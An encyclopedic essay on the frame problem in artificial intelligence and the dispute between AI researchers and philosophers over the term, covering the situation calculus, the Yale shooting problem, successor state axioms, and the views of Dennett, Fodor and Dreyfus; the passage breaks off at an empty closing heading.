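# The Robot's Dilemma volumes and the dispute over what the frame problem is

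## What problem did McCarthy and Hayes name in 1969?

In artificial intelligence, the frame problem is the difficulty of describing, in formal logic, what an action leaves unchanged. The computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named it in 1969. Philosophers later used the name for much larger questions about how a mind picks out what is relevant, and some AI researchers objected. Two collections of essays contain most of the dispute. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn edited *The Robot's Dilemma* (1987), and he and Kenneth Ford edited *The Robot's Dilemma Revisited* (1996), which grew out of talks at a 1989 workshop. The contributors disagree about what the problem is as well as how to solve it. In an essay for the later volume, *The frame problem blues. Once more, with feeling* (1994), Pylyshyn remarked that some writers had split the problem into parts and then declared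 that the hard parts were not the real frame problem. Whether they were justified in doing so depends on the original problem, which is narrow enough to state exactly.

### Situations, actions and a painted block

McCarthy and Hayes wanted a program that decides what to do by proving that a plan will reach its goal. *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969) sets out a notation for such proofs, the situation calculus. A situation is the complete state of the universe at an instant. Nobody can write one down in full, so the program has only some facts about it. A fluent is a property whose value can differ between situations, such as the colour of a block. An action leads from one situation to another. In the simplified form that later writers use, result(a, s) is the situation that follows when somebody carries out action a in situation s.

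McCarthy and Hayes encountered the problem when they tried to prove that a person who looks up a telephone number and dials it will get into conversation with the person at the other end. The proof failed because the premises did not guarantee that the caller would still have a telephone after consulting the phone book, or that the other person would still be at home. McCarthy and Hayes repaired the proof by adding both facts to the premise about looking up numbers, and admitted that the additions were "quite ad hoc".

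The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, an entry by the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, has a simpler case. Block A is red and stands in the house. Somebody paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Two effect axioms, one per action, describe what these actions do:

- colour(x, result(paint(x, c), s)) = c
- position(x, result(move(x, p), s)) = p

Call the starting situation S0, the situation after the painting S1, and the situation after the move S2. From the colour axiom it follows that A is blue in S1, and from the position axiom that A is in the garden in S2. Anyone would add that A is still blue in S2. That conclusion does not follow. In classical logic a conclusion follows only if it is true in every possible case in which the premises are true, and both axioms are true in a world where moving an object turns it green. To exclude such worlds the programmer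 has to add frame axioms, which state that a given action does not change a given property:

- colour(x, result(move(x, p), s)) = colour(x, s)
- position(x, result(paint(x, c), s)) = position(x, s)

Now the colour of A in S2 is the same as in S1, which is blue, so the proof succeeds. The axiom about painting is also needed, because without it one could not prove that A was still in the house in S1.

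Two extra axioms are manageable, but the number grows quickly. McCarthy and Hayes warned that for n actions and m fluents, one might have to write mn such conditions. With 20 actions and 50 properties, there are 1,000 pairs. If each action changes two properties, effect axioms cover 40 pairs and the remaining 960 need frame axioms. Even 960 is too low when there are several objects. In *The Frame Problem Today*, a draft paper, McCarthy (1987) needed four frame axioms for just moving and painting, because painting one block must also leave the other blocks' colours unchanged, and moving one must also leave the others where they are. By that count, the 40 pairs also need frame axioms for the unaffected objects, which brings the total to 1,000.

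Apart from the problem of length, McCarthy thought human performance showed that frame axioms were unnecessary. In an abstract for a 1987 workshop, he observed that people are not conscious of large numbers of such facts and do not recite them when explaining what an action does. The axioms are also fragile because, as Gryz (2013) points out in *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy*, they depend on context. For example, the axiom that lifting block B leaves the top of block C clear is false whenever lifting B causes block D to land on C.

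### Why "frame"

The frame problem is named after a remedy. McCarthy and Hayes suggested attaching a group of fluents to a "frame" and describing an action by the fluents it changes, with all the others presumed unchanged. McCarthy later traced the word to the co-ordinate frames of geometry, where one can alter a point's height and leave its other co-ordinates as they were. He compared it to an assignment statement in a programming language, which changes the value of one variable and leaves the rest alone. The word has no connection with the "frames" in Minsky's *A Framework for Representing Knowledge* (1974), which are large structured packets of knowledge. By 1987 some researchers were speaking of the "persistence problem", and McCarthy wrote that "maybe that's a better name". He also conceded that the 1969 paper had not explained the matter clearly enough. Both admissions bear on the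 later dispute, because a newcomer cannot tell from the word "frame" that the problem concerns what stays the same.

McCarthy did not think the remedy was adequate either. It reduces the number of axioms to roughly the number of actions, but someone must attach every new fluent to a frame, which requires knowing how the frames are set up. McCarthy wanted a system that could learn facts one at a time, as people do, from someone who knows nothing about its internal workings.

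### The STRIPS convention

Builders of working programs mostly took a short cut. STRIPS, a planning program that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson described in 1971, keeps a database of what is true now. Each action comes with a list of facts to delete and a list of facts to add, and everything else stays. McCarthy summed up the convention in his notes *The Frame Problem in the 1980s* (1980) as the rule that nothing changes except what is said to change. The AI researcher Drew McDermott later called the general practice the sleeping-dog strategy. The program updates the facts that are known to have changed and leaves the rest alone, without spending time confirming that they still hold.

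The convention works only if the vocabulary is restricted. Suppose block A is on B, B is on C, and the database also contains the derived fact that A is above C. When the robot moves A onto D, the program deletes "A is on B" and adds "A is on D". Because "above" was not listed among the things the action changes, the database still has A above C, which is now false. Treating "on" as primary and recomputing "above" from it fixes this. McCarthy doubted that this fix would extend to ordinary knowledge, where there is no clear line between primary and secondary facts. If Pat went from Palo Alto to Boston, whether Pat's car and clothes went too depends on whether Pat was moving house or taking a trip. The general problem of how to represent an action's indirect effects is called the ramification problem.

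STRIPS also lost some expressive power. It can record only what is true in a single situation, as McCarthy noted, so it cannot compare one situation with another.

### Inertia, defaults and the Yale shooting problem

McCarthy's notes compare the STRIPS principle with a different one: nothing changes except what one can *show* to change. Under this principle, one need not state the change in "above" separately, because it follows by deduction from the change in "on". The logician needs a general assumption that a property stays as it was unless there is reason to think that it changed, which researchers call the common sense law of inertia.

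Classical logic cannot express a default rule because it is monotonic, which means that a new premise can add conclusions but can never remove one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of moving an object into a pot of paint. Someone who has asserted that moving an object never changes its colour, and then adds that this move does, gets a contradiction instead of the intended exception. They could have written the exception into the axiom beforehand, but the list of exceptions has no end.

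McCarthy and Hayes had found the same open-endedness in the conditions an action needs to succeed. A phone call fails if the page is torn out of the phone book, if somebody has inked over the number, if the line is down, and so on. The impossibility of listing every such condition is the qualification problem. They very tentatively proposed an operator meaning "normally" to deal with it, and suggested that something similar might deal with frames.

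Non-monotonic reasoning, in which a new premise can remove an earlier conclusion, made the suggestion precise. In 1980 the logician Raymond Reiter published a logic with default rules. A default rule allows a conclusion to be drawn from a premise if some further statement is consistent with everything else one can derive. His rule for the frame problem is that if a fact holds in situation s, and it is consistent to assume that it still holds after action a, one concludes that it does. This single schema replaces the thousand axioms. If somebody later adds that the block went into the paint pot, the assumption is no longer consistent and the conclusion is withdrawn. McCarthy's own method, circumscription, uses an axiom that facts persist through an event unless they are "abnormal" with respect to it, and accepts only the interpretations in which as few things as possible are abnormal.

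In 1985, responding to an essay by the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1985), McCarthy agreed with McDermott that non-monotonic reasoning had "essentially solved" the frame problem proper. The following year McDermott helped to show that it had not solved the problem, at least not yet.

Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tried the method on a story with three events. A man, whom later writers call Fred, is alive. Somebody loads a gun, waits, and then shoots him. Under the axioms, the gun is loaded after the loading, and a shot from a loaded gun kills Fred, so the shot is abnormal with respect to his being alive. All normal facts persist. No axiom links waiting to any change. In the expected outcome, the gun stays loaded during the wait and Fred dies, so the only abnormality is at the shot.

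The axioms also allow Fred to stay alive through the shot. In that case the gun cannot have been loaded when it was fired, so it must have come unloaded during the wait. This story also involves exactly one abnormality, at the wait. Circumscription does not favor either story, so it implies only that Fred ends up alive or dead. Hanks and McDermott got the same result in a version of default logic.

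Hanks and McDermott saw that common sense settles the earlier events first, so that an abnormality comes as late as possible. Yoav Shoham and Vladimir Lifschitz had each already proposed a way to build this preference into the logic. Hanks and McDermott objected that if one has to work out the right preference beforehand and then contrive an axiom to express it, the preference is the real theory of the reasoning and the logic adds nothing of substance. This was a fair objection to the hope that one general-purpose logic would produce common sense unaided, but it was premature as a verdict on default rules.

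Lifschitz explains why in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* (2015). Hanks and McDermott had tested a default about abnormality rather than Reiter's rule, which nobody had yet tried on any specific domain in 1987. Reiter's rule proved useful through logic programming, where the effect of an action is written as a one-way rule, such as deriving "Fred is dead" from "the gun is loaded and somebody fires it". The unwanted ending requires inferring "the gun was not loaded" from "Fred is alive", which a one-way rule does not allow.

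### How the technical problem stands

Reiter himself found a solution in 1991 that does without defaults. One recent thesis, *Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (2024), credits Andrew Haas, Edwin Pednault and Lenhart Schubert with the ideas he combined. The trick is to go property by property instead of action by action. For each fluent one writes a single successor state axiom that covers every way in which the fluent can change. For colour it would be:

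- x has colour c after action a if and only if a was painting x with c, or x already had colour c and a was not painting x.

Moving a block does not change its colour, so it follows without a frame axiom that the block in the garden is still blue. According to the survey *Reasoning About Action and Change* (2024), the number of axioms is about the number of fluents. In the example above, that means 50 axioms instead of up to 1,000.

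Because the axiom uses "if and only if", it is true only if its author knows everything that can change a colour. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, calls such assumptions "hugely and implausibly bold", and Reiter himself qualified the simple solution in his title with "(sometimes)". The restriction concerns the same difficulty McCarthy had identified in another 1987 abstract, where he wrote that the problem is easy when the actions and fluents are fixed in advance and most acute when the system must be ready to hear about new ones. Defaults handle additions better, because a new property persists under the same rule as the old ones and nobody has to rewrite anything.

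Short axioms do not guarantee short proofs, either. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, holds that successor state axioms solve only the representational side of the problem. They leave the inferential side, which is carrying each unchanged fact forward through each action. McCarthy had already argued that such proofs need not be long. If a thousand actions all move blocks, a system that can reason about whole classes of actions and fluents can conclude in one step that no colour has changed. He admitted that this required more than anybody had yet put into a set of axioms.

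Shanahan's 1997 book, *Solving the Frame Problem*, reviews the rival approaches. His own solution keeps circumscription but applies it to the descriptions of events and their effects separately, before adding the axiom that facts persist. This avoids the conclusion that the gun comes unloaded and Fred survives. He later wrote in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the technical problem is "more-or-less solved", though a full solution must also handle simultaneous actions, continuous change, and actions with uncertain or indirect effects. Shanahan is hardly a neutral judge, and Gryz is more sceptical. Gryz finds that no repair of the Yale shooting problem fully succeeded, but he relies on a survey that Leora Morgenstern published in 1996. Lifschitz's evidence, from 2001, is better. It is a program that used the frame default to work out whether the Space Shuttle could still manoeuvre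 after several parts of its control system had failed. Its designers chose defaults over axioms of Reiter's later kind because flipping a switch on the Shuttle had many indirect effects, and those axioms do not extend easily to such effects.

Logicians now mostly treat the problem as solved. *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2024) mentions in passing that successor state axioms provide a solution, and *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus* (2025) simply uses them to model objects that break when dropped. A related difficulty has appeared in language models. *ProRAC* (2025), which has such models work out the state of the world after each action, found that they altered objects unrelated to the action, missed indirect effects, and invented extra preconditions. The paper links these errors to the frame, ramification and qualification problems. The resemblance is real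 but loose, because when a language model wrongly changes a block's color, the cause is not a missing frame axiom.

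## What did the philosophers in The Robot's Dilemma mean by the frame problem?

The philosophers in *The Robot's Dilemma* meant different things by the frame problem. Daniel Dennett brought the term into philosophy in 1978, using it for the question of how a creature with many beliefs about the world can update them after it acts so that they stay roughly true. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Jerry Fodor asked how a robot's program determines which beliefs to re-evaluate, given what the robot has started to do. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, neither question belongs to formal logic or specifically concerns what an action leaves unchanged.

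Dietrich and Fields (1995), in *The role of the frame problem in Fodor's modularity thesis*, describe the shift as a change of perspective. McCarthy and Hayes looked at the machine from outside, where a designer has to write suitable axioms, while Dennett and Fodor looked from inside, where the machine has to revise its beliefs correctly and quickly. The two are connected because the machine uses the designer's axioms, but a designer could replace a thousand frame axioms with one default rule and still have a machine that cannot find the fact it needs.

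### Dennett's three robots

In *Cognitive Wheels*, an essay first published in 1984 and reprinted by Pylyshyn in 1987, Dennett takes the frame problem to be how an agent that knows a great deal finds and uses the right part of it in time to act. He introduces the problem with a story.

A robot called R1 learns that its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knew this but had not realised that pulling out the wagon would also bring out the bomb. Its designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of a plan before acting. R1D1 has just proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and is starting to prove that the wheels will turn more times than there are wheels, when the bomb explodes. The next model, R2D1, labels each implication as relevant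 or irrelevant. It is still outside the room, adding to a list of implications to ignore, when the bomb goes off.

R1 has the same fault as the STRIPS convention, known as the ramification problem. Dennett notes that if a plan for a midnight snack mentions carrying the plate to the table but not the turkey on it, a program of this kind leaves the turkey in the kitchen.

R1D1 can deduce that the bomb will come along, but it can make endlessly many other deductions, and nothing makes it reach that one early. Shorter axioms would not have saved R1D1, even though the colour of the walls makes this look like the narrow frame problem. With a single default rule, it could still draw just as many pointless conclusions about walls.

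R2D1 fails because it has to consider an implication before it can label it irrelevant. Dennett supports the point with Minsky's remark that, in monotonic logic, adding axioms about relevance would leave all the old unwanted conclusions in place and add new ones about their irrelevance. Non-monotonic logic can withdraw conclusions, so the remark doesn't strictly apply to it. But withdrawing a conclusion because it may be false is different from never drawing it, and Dennett wants a system that ignores most of what it knows without first looking through it.

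Anyone who makes a turkey sandwich at midnight relies on knowing that beer in the glass is no longer in the bottle, and that mayonnaise does not dissolve knives. Dennett thinks philosophers missed how hard it is to explain the use of such knowledge because they explained thought by the meanings of ideas and never asked about the mechanism. On Hume's account, a child whose parents spank her for taking cookies comes to connect the cookie jar with pain, and so leaves it alone. Stopping is sensible given what pain means, but that does not explain how the idea of pain makes her stop instead of making her recite poetry. Dennett compares this to explaining how a magician saws a lady in half by saying that he only makes it look as if he does. He therefore calls the frame problem a new problem in epistemology, the theory of knowledge, discovered through AI research.

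Dennett's version of the frame problem also includes the qualification problem. In a story he borrows from McCarthy, three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a rowboat that seats two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. A dunce suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge, because nobody said there wasn't one. He then suggests a helicopter, and when he hears the proper solution, he objects that the boat might leak. Sensible people ignore bridges and leaks until someone mentions them. Dennett treats this as the same talent that R2D1 lacks, which is debatable, because the dunce's problem is what he is willing to assume, while R2D1's is how it spends its time.

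### Is it induction under another name?

Dennett distinguishes the frame problem from the problem of induction, which is how to justify beliefs about what one has not observed on the basis of what one has. Some people had thought the frame problem was merely the problem of induction, since a planner needs good expectations about the future. To show the difference, he supposes that R1D1 has the correct probability for every effect of its actions that it could detect. It believes with probability 0.7864 that the wheels will make an audible noise, 0.999996 that there will be no live elephants in the room, and 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon. It has nothing left to learn about these matters, but it still has to find the belief about the bomb among all the others.

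This separates the two problems, though the example is a little artificial. A robot with every correct conditional probability would only need to look up the probability that its battery survives if it pulls the wagon. Real agents have no such table of probabilities, so they have to work out the answer from separate facts about bombs and wagons, and to do that they need to know which facts to use.

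James Fetzer argued in 1991 that the frame problem is an instance of the problem of induction, because both require justifying some inferences about the future over others. His argument fits the law of inertia, which is an assumption about the future, but not Dennett's robot R1D1, whose inferences are all justified already.

Dennett remarked that a walking encyclopedia would walk over a cliff, despite its knowledge of cliffs and gravity, unless it could find the right bits of knowledge at the right time. McCarthy objected in his notes, *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels*, that an encyclopedia would not even walk without a mechanism that reasons from the facts to a decision and then acts. But he admitted that nobody had built a general mechanism of this kind and that the obstacles were poorly understood, which leaves him closer to Dennett than he sounds.

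The philosopher Clark Glymour commented on Dennett's chapter in the same volume. He took the problem to be how to find the material in a vast store that is relevant to a task. Stated this way, the problem has no special connection with actions, or even with change. In a later essay, *Android Epistemology for Babies*, Glymour looks to principles of causal inference for a developmental answer.

Pylyshyn, the editor, held a similar view. In a passage from his preface that Salay quotes in *Why Dreyfus' Frame Problem Argument Cannot Justify Anti-Representational AI*, he reported that many people saw relevance as the heart of the frame problem. He expected it to remain serious long after researchers had dealt with "all the minor technical problems", such as the need for frame axioms, which was the problem posed in 1969.

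### Images and skills

John Haugeland asked how a thinker can keep track of important side effects without constantly checking for them. According to Lormand, Haugeland suggested that the mind might use images in addition to sentences, or instead of them.

A scale model shows why this might help. Suppose a robot kept track of a stack of blocks with a miniature stack instead of a list of facts. When it moves the miniature of block A, A's position relative to every other block changes at once. The robot doesn't have to update "above", the relation that caused trouble for STRIPS, because the model contains no separate record of it. Similarly, if R1 had first pulled a miniature wagon, the miniature bomb would have moved with it. But the advantage is mostly limited to spatial relations, since selling a lamp changes who owns it without changing how a picture of it looks.

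Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, and his brother Stuart thought that people mostly exercise practical skills without representing the relevant facts. In a later paper, Hubert Dreyfus described skills as dispositions to respond to what a situation calls for. A thinker that worked this way would not have to search its beliefs for the relevant ones, because it would not be working from a store of beliefs.

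Hubert Dreyfus also argued that the usual approach could not succeed. What matters about an action depends on the context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a robot taking a cup out of a cupboard. If the robot is making tea, it matters that the cup can now be filled, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf is now bare. So the program has to recognise the context. Suppose it has a packet of knowledge for each kind of situation, such as a birthday party, where an exchange of gifts is significant. To select the birthday packet from millions of others, it must already have identified which features of the scene are relevant, which seems to require another packet, and so on without end. According to Gryz, Dreyfus therefore regarded the frame problem as a pseudoproblem created by a mistaken model of human intelligence.

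The regress argument is weaker than it looks. In *What's the Problem with the Frame Problem?*, Chow (2013) answers a similar argument of Fodor's by pointing out that a few simple cues might be enough to identify a situation. Candles on a cake could bring birthdays to mind without anyone first deciding that candles are relevant. Such cues will sometimes mislead, as people's first impressions do. Salay accepts the regress but disputes what follows from it. She thinks it counts against systems that assign meanings to things without being involved in the world, and that a system that is involved might still use representations of some kind.

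### Fodor and Hamlet's problem

Fodor's contribution has the widest scope. He asks how a rational mind settles which evidence to consider before it decides what to believe, and calls this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". Sperber and Wilson (1996) call his version "the loosest and grandest reinterpretation of all" in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, a reply to two of his defenders. They list several other descriptions he gave, including "just the problem of nondemonstrative inference". Nondemonstrative inference is reasoning whose premises support a conclusion without guaranteeing it.

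Fodor reached this point through his theory of the mind, which held that perception is the work of modules, each of which can draw on only a small stock of information. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal even to someone who has measured them, because the visual system has no access to the measurement. The central processes that fix beliefs have no such restriction. Chow gives the example of wondering whether there is beer in a friend's fridge. The result of tonight's football match matters only if one also believes that the friend's team was playing and that he drinks too much whenever it wins.

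Fodor thought science works the same way. As Dietrich and Fields describe his view, evidence for a hypothesis can come from anywhere in what one already knows, so that "our botany constrains our astronomy", and how well supported a hypothesis is depends on how well supported all the others are. Fodor treated forming ordinary beliefs as equivalent to confirming scientific hypotheses. If he was right, explaining how a robot should update its beliefs requires explaining how scientists weigh evidence, which nobody can yet do. He therefore claimed that the frame problem "goes as deep as the analysis of rationality".

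By then the frame problem had little to do with its original subject. In a version of the essay that Chow quotes, Fodor writes that the problem has nothing in particular to do with action, since a mind has to accommodate any new state of affairs, whether or not the mind caused it.

### Fridgeons

Fodor's best-known argument returns to the question of what stays the same. He argues against the sleeping-dog strategy, which people usually defend by saying that most events leave most facts unchanged. Fodor objects that "most facts" has no meaning until one has decided what to count as a fact. This objection is deeper than the easy one, which is that some events, such as a bomb explosion, change a great deal.

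To show this, Fodor invents the predicate "is a fridgeon". Something is a fridgeon at a given time if and only if it is a particle and his fridge is on at that time. When he switches on the fridge, every particle in the universe becomes a fridgeon, and when he switches it off, they all stop being fridgeons.

For example, suppose a robot keeps track of 50 ordinary facts about a kitchen, and switching on the fridge changes two of them. The other 48 persist, so the law of inertia seems reliable. Now suppose the robot also keeps track of whether each of 1,000 particles is a fridgeon. Switching on the fridge now changes 1,002 of the 1,050 facts, so hardly any persist, even though the kitchen and the event are the same as before.

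So the law of inertia is a good assumption only for some vocabularies. Anyone would leave out "fridgeon", but Fodor wanted to know what principle excludes it. He complained that programmers choose the properties in their databases case by case, in an "unsystematic and unprincipled" way. Without some account of what counts as a fact, he concluded, the sleeping-dog strategy is empty. According to Gryz, Fodor saw the same gap in science. Scientists try to change an existing theory as little as possible when new data come in, but nobody knows how to write theories in a standard notation that would make "as little as possible" precise.

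The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this with a puzzle about induction that Nelson Goodman published in 1954. Goodman's predicate "grue" applies before a certain time only to green things, and after that time only to blue things. Every emerald examined before then is both green and grue. The same observations seem to support both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", though they imply different colors for emeralds after that time. Induction and inertia both give sensible results only with the right predicates.

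### Two replies to Fodor

Shanahan's reply in the encyclopedia is that fridgeons present no difficulty for logic. One definition covers them all:

- x is a fridgeon in situation s if and only if x is a particle in s and Fodor's fridge is on in s.

The program stores whether the fridge is on and deduces the rest when asked, just as it can deduce "above" from "on". It needs no separate axioms for the particles, so the narrow frame problem is no harder than before. In Shanahan's view, the remaining question of which objects and properties belong in the description of the world is metaphysical. An engineer can answer it by trial and error for each application. That would not satisfy Fodor, who wanted to know how a mind could choose its own vocabulary without a programmer.

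Gryz doubts that invented predicates are needed to make the point. The location of an elementary particle is a natural property, and it changes far more often than Fodor's fridge goes on or off. People ignore it because it makes no difference to what they do. Choosing predicates may then just be choosing relevant properties, which would reduce Fodor's argument to Dennett's problem.

Sperber and Wilson, an anthropologist and a linguist, reject Fodor's standard of rationality. Fodor had called modules irrational because, unlike central processes, they reach conclusions without using all the relevant evidence available. But nobody's central processes meet that standard either. Someone cooking for Granny remembers that she likes Italian food and raves about a restaurant known for its osso bucco, so they make osso bucco. They don't recall that she once said good veal had become impossible to find.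 Their choice is reasonable even though that remark was relevant and in their memory.

Sperber and Wilson's alternative is to judge a piece of information's relevance by weighing how much it changes one's beliefs against the effort it takes to process. Since the mind cannot survey every combination of facts, it starts with whatever is easiest to notice or remember. This works better than chance because evolution and learning have made useful things easy to notice. Their modest answer to Hamlet's problem is that several lines of thought compete for attention, and the mind drops one when it stops yielding results. They admit that this would end some very promising lines of thought too early.

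Dietrich and Fields make a similar but stronger objection. They argue that people usually discover what was relevant only afterwards, so no computer or other physical system could meet Fodor's standard. *Frame Problems, Fodor's Challenge, and Practical Reason*, a later dissertation, also traces his argument to a norm of rationality that nobody can satisfy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor answered such appeals to human limits by saying that even if people consider only some of the evidence, someone still has to explain how they determine which evidence to consider. This seems right, and it is a much smaller demand than his original one. Sperber and Wilson have at least the beginnings of an explanation, though they leave most of the details to future theories of memory.

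Sperber and Wilson also explain why nobody thinks about fridgeons. Someone who learns that the fridge is on could infer that any particle is now a fridgeon, but nothing further follows from that. Someone who learns that food is refrigerated can infer that it will keep longer and taste different, and those facts have further consequences. People therefore favour concepts that belong to some causal theory. Sperber and Wilson concede that bad concepts, such as those of astrology, can also be rich in consequences, but they add that cognition mostly serves its biological function through theories that are roughly true. This plausibly explains how people came to have useful concepts, but it doesn't give a robot's designer a rule for identifying them.

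## Why did Hayes, McDermott and McCarthy object to the philosophers' use of the term?

According to Lormand, Hayes and McDermott protested that the questions Dennett, Haugeland and Fodor were asking had no connection with the original frame problem. Hayes called his chapter *What the Frame Problem Is and Isn't*, and McDermott called his *We've Been Framed: Or, Why AI Is Innocent of the Frame Problem*. Fodor concluded in his 1987 chapter that the frame problem was too important to leave "to the hackers". Hayes, who had helped to name it, answered in the same volume that Fodor "doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas". Sperber and Wilson quote both remarks. McCarthy objected too, but more mildly and mostly in working notes and letters.

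They had several independent objections. One was that the philosophers were using the term for a different problem. Another was that this confusion made a manageable technical difficulty look like proof that AI must fail. McDermott's title also suggests the objection that people who build robots were being blamed for a gap in everyone's understanding of thought.

### Too few conclusions or too many

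The objectors had a strong case that the philosophers had changed the subject. In 1969, McCarthy and Hayes could prove too little, because their premises did not guarantee that the caller still had a telephone. Dennett's robot R1D1 has the opposite problem, since it can prove any number of things, most of them useless.

Writers on the frame problem often confuse the two. Dietrich and Fields, for instance, describe the 1969 problem as one of blocking a vast number of inferences about what an action has not changed. But McCarthy and Hayes wanted to be able to draw those inferences, and objected only to writing an axiom for each. McDermott wrote in his chapter, in a passage that Dietrich and Fields quote, that people often used "frame problem" for the other difficulty, that of getting machines to make "all the useful inferences in a situation without any of the useless ones".

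In *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels*, McCarthy separated the two by imagining a "Missouri program", presumably named after Missouri's nickname, the Show-Me State. The program checks an argument, supplied by some other mechanism, that the robot should do something, but it never works out what to do itself. Given the steps of Dennett's midnight snack, it could check that they lead to a snack. McCarthy thought that even this program would be hard to build.

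The narrow frame problem arises for a Missouri program, which checks arguments but doesn't have to find them, because an argument with a missing frame axiom fails the check. R1D1's problem doesn't arise for it, because if somebody gave the program a proof that the bomb would come out with the wagon, it could approve the proof without having to search for it. McCarthy called the checking part epistemological and the searching part heuristic, and in his 1987 draft, *The Frame Problem Today*, he declined to discuss the heuristic part at all. Dennett called his own problem a deep "epistemological" one, though it belonged to the part McCarthy called heuristic, and this probably added to the confusion.

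McCarthy also thought the philosophers had not looked closely enough at the technical work. In 1984, Haugeland sent him an overview of the frame problem. McCarthy replied that AI researchers had tackled the problem in several ways, but that Haugeland had not described any of them precisely and seemed to have invented his own approach. McCarthy enclosed a draft on circumscription and insisted that even a philosophical discussion needed that level of logical detail.

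### Who widened the term?

It is harder to show that philosophers were the first to broaden the term. In 1973, Hayes himself defined the problem in *The Frame Problem and Related Problems in Artificial Intelligence* as "the problem of finding adequate collections of laws of motion". Dietrich and Fields, who quote the definition, explain that a law of motion is a rule for how the world changes from one situation to the next. An adequate collection therefore has to get right both what changes and what stays the same. Hayes's example was a child who moves one toy block and knows that the others will stay where they are. He asked what assertions would capture that knowledge.

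This is wider than a complaint about the number of axioms, but it supports Dennett less than it seems to. In a summary of the 1973 paper, Furcy (1999) explains that Hayes proposed replacing the many frame axioms with a few general "frame rules", and that he rewrote STRIPS and another system, MICRO-PLANNER, in those terms. The drawback was that new rules of inference could make the logic inconsistent, so a solution would also need a way to enforce consistency. Furcy adds that Hayes dealt separately with a "related problem" of how an agent keeps its beliefs consistent as new observations come in, which is close to what Dennett called the frame problem five years later. Hayes had therefore already distinguished the two problems, which makes his irritation in 1987 easier to understand.

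Other AI researchers, not just philosophers, used the term less carefully. Bertram Raphael wrote in 1976 of maintaining "an appropriate informational context or frame of reference" at each stage of solving a problem. Jon Doyle wrote in 1980 that people sometimes used the name for the problem of "describing and performing" the updating of beliefs efficiently. Dietrich and Fields cite both, along with Dennett's, as versions of the problem seen from inside the machine. A reader who learned the term from Raphael or Doyle would have had no reason to think it concerned only the length of a list of axioms.

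McCarthy's own usage was not settled either. In *The Frame Problem in the 1980s*, he began with the narrow definition and immediately moved on to a "somewhat more general problem", how to express knowledge of the consequences of actions. In the same notes, writing about a January 1980 meeting with "Dan" and "John H.", almost certainly Dennett and Haugeland, he said that the frame problem might be "the left ear of the elephant" and the qualification problem the elephant. Hayes thought the frame problem was separate and easier. McCarthy suspected that this was only because Hayes believed he had a solution, in a notation based on "histories" instead of situations.

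McCarthy, like the philosophers, wondered whether the frame problem was part of something larger, so the dispute was not simply a case of philosophers inflating the engineers' clean technical problem. But the larger problem he had in mind was still one of representation. It concerned the inability to list every condition for a phone call to succeed, which is different from the inability to remember the right fact in time.

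Lars-Erik Janlert fits worst into either camp. Lormand places him in AI, but he read the problem broadly. His dissertation, *Studies in Knowledge Representation*, separates the frame problem from the prediction, revision, qualification and book-keeping problems. This leaves the problem of finding a form of representation that can describe a complex, changing world adequately and efficiently. Janlert argued that the metaphysics of the world in question determines this form. Gryz reports that, in his chapter in *The Robot's Dilemma*, Janlert held that McCarthy's notion of a situation was the wrong basis for a metaphysics of change.

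Janlert's reading is broad, but it is closest to Fodor's worry about which properties a robot should keep track of, not Dennett's about running out of time. McCarthy, who had commented on an earlier version in *Notes on "Modelling change"* (1983), took it as "a philosopher's reaction". He complained that Janlert, like almost all philosophers, did not see the value of formalisms with limited capability. He also thought it unfair to suggest that he and Hayes had expected the situation calculus to solve everything, since it was the best they could do at the time. But he agreed with Janlert that the frame problem was a case of the qualification problem, which he had only tentatively suggested in 1980.

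### Dennett's defence of taking the name

Dennett apologised to McCarthy and Hayes for joining "those who would appropriate their term", and said that he would use it for the larger problem, "the whole pudding", a phrase he took from Hayes's letters. Hayes may have used the phrase to distinguish the larger problem from the part he was working on, so it does not show that he approved of Dennett's usage.

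Dennett, however, argued that if each solution to the narrow problem pushes a deeper difficulty into another part of the broader problem, the name might be better kept for that deeper difficulty.

There is plenty of evidence that difficulties do move in this way. STRIPS dispensed with frame axioms but left the turkey in the kitchen. Reiter's successor state axioms are short, but whoever writes them must know everything that can change a given property. Dennett's example is the work of Minsky and Roger Schank, who gave programs packets of knowledge about stereotyped situations. He saw this as an attempt to "pre-solve" the frame problems a program was likely to meet. Such a program does well while the world follows the stereotype, but when events take an unexpected turn, it behaves like an insect stuck in a routine until a designer adds a provision for that case. Janlert later argued similarly,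 in a line Gryz quotes, that there would be little point in solving the frame problem if it meant "unsolving" another problem.

But the argument works only if the displaced difficulty is the same each time. Missing a side effect, having to know every cause and coping badly with surprises look like separate difficulties, and none of them is the one R1D1 had. They may share a source, but Dennett did not establish one. His argument is a good reason to doubt claims to have solved the narrow problem when the solution has been tested only on toy examples, but a weaker reason to give the other difficulties the same name.

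In *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels*, McCarthy proposed keeping "frame problem" for the narrow question and inventing a more descriptive name for the general one. He liked "prediction problem", which McDermott had been using, and also suggested "the problem of formalizing qualitative prediction information". He agreed with almost all the rest of Dennett's essay.

The proposal was sensible, but the new names would also have caused confusion. McCarthy thought Dennett was concerned with how to express facts about the effects of actions. But Dennett's robot R1D1 fails even when all its predictions are correct, so the name "prediction problem" doesn't cover its failure. So the engineers had also misread the philosophers to some extent.

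### A manageable problem or a fatal one?

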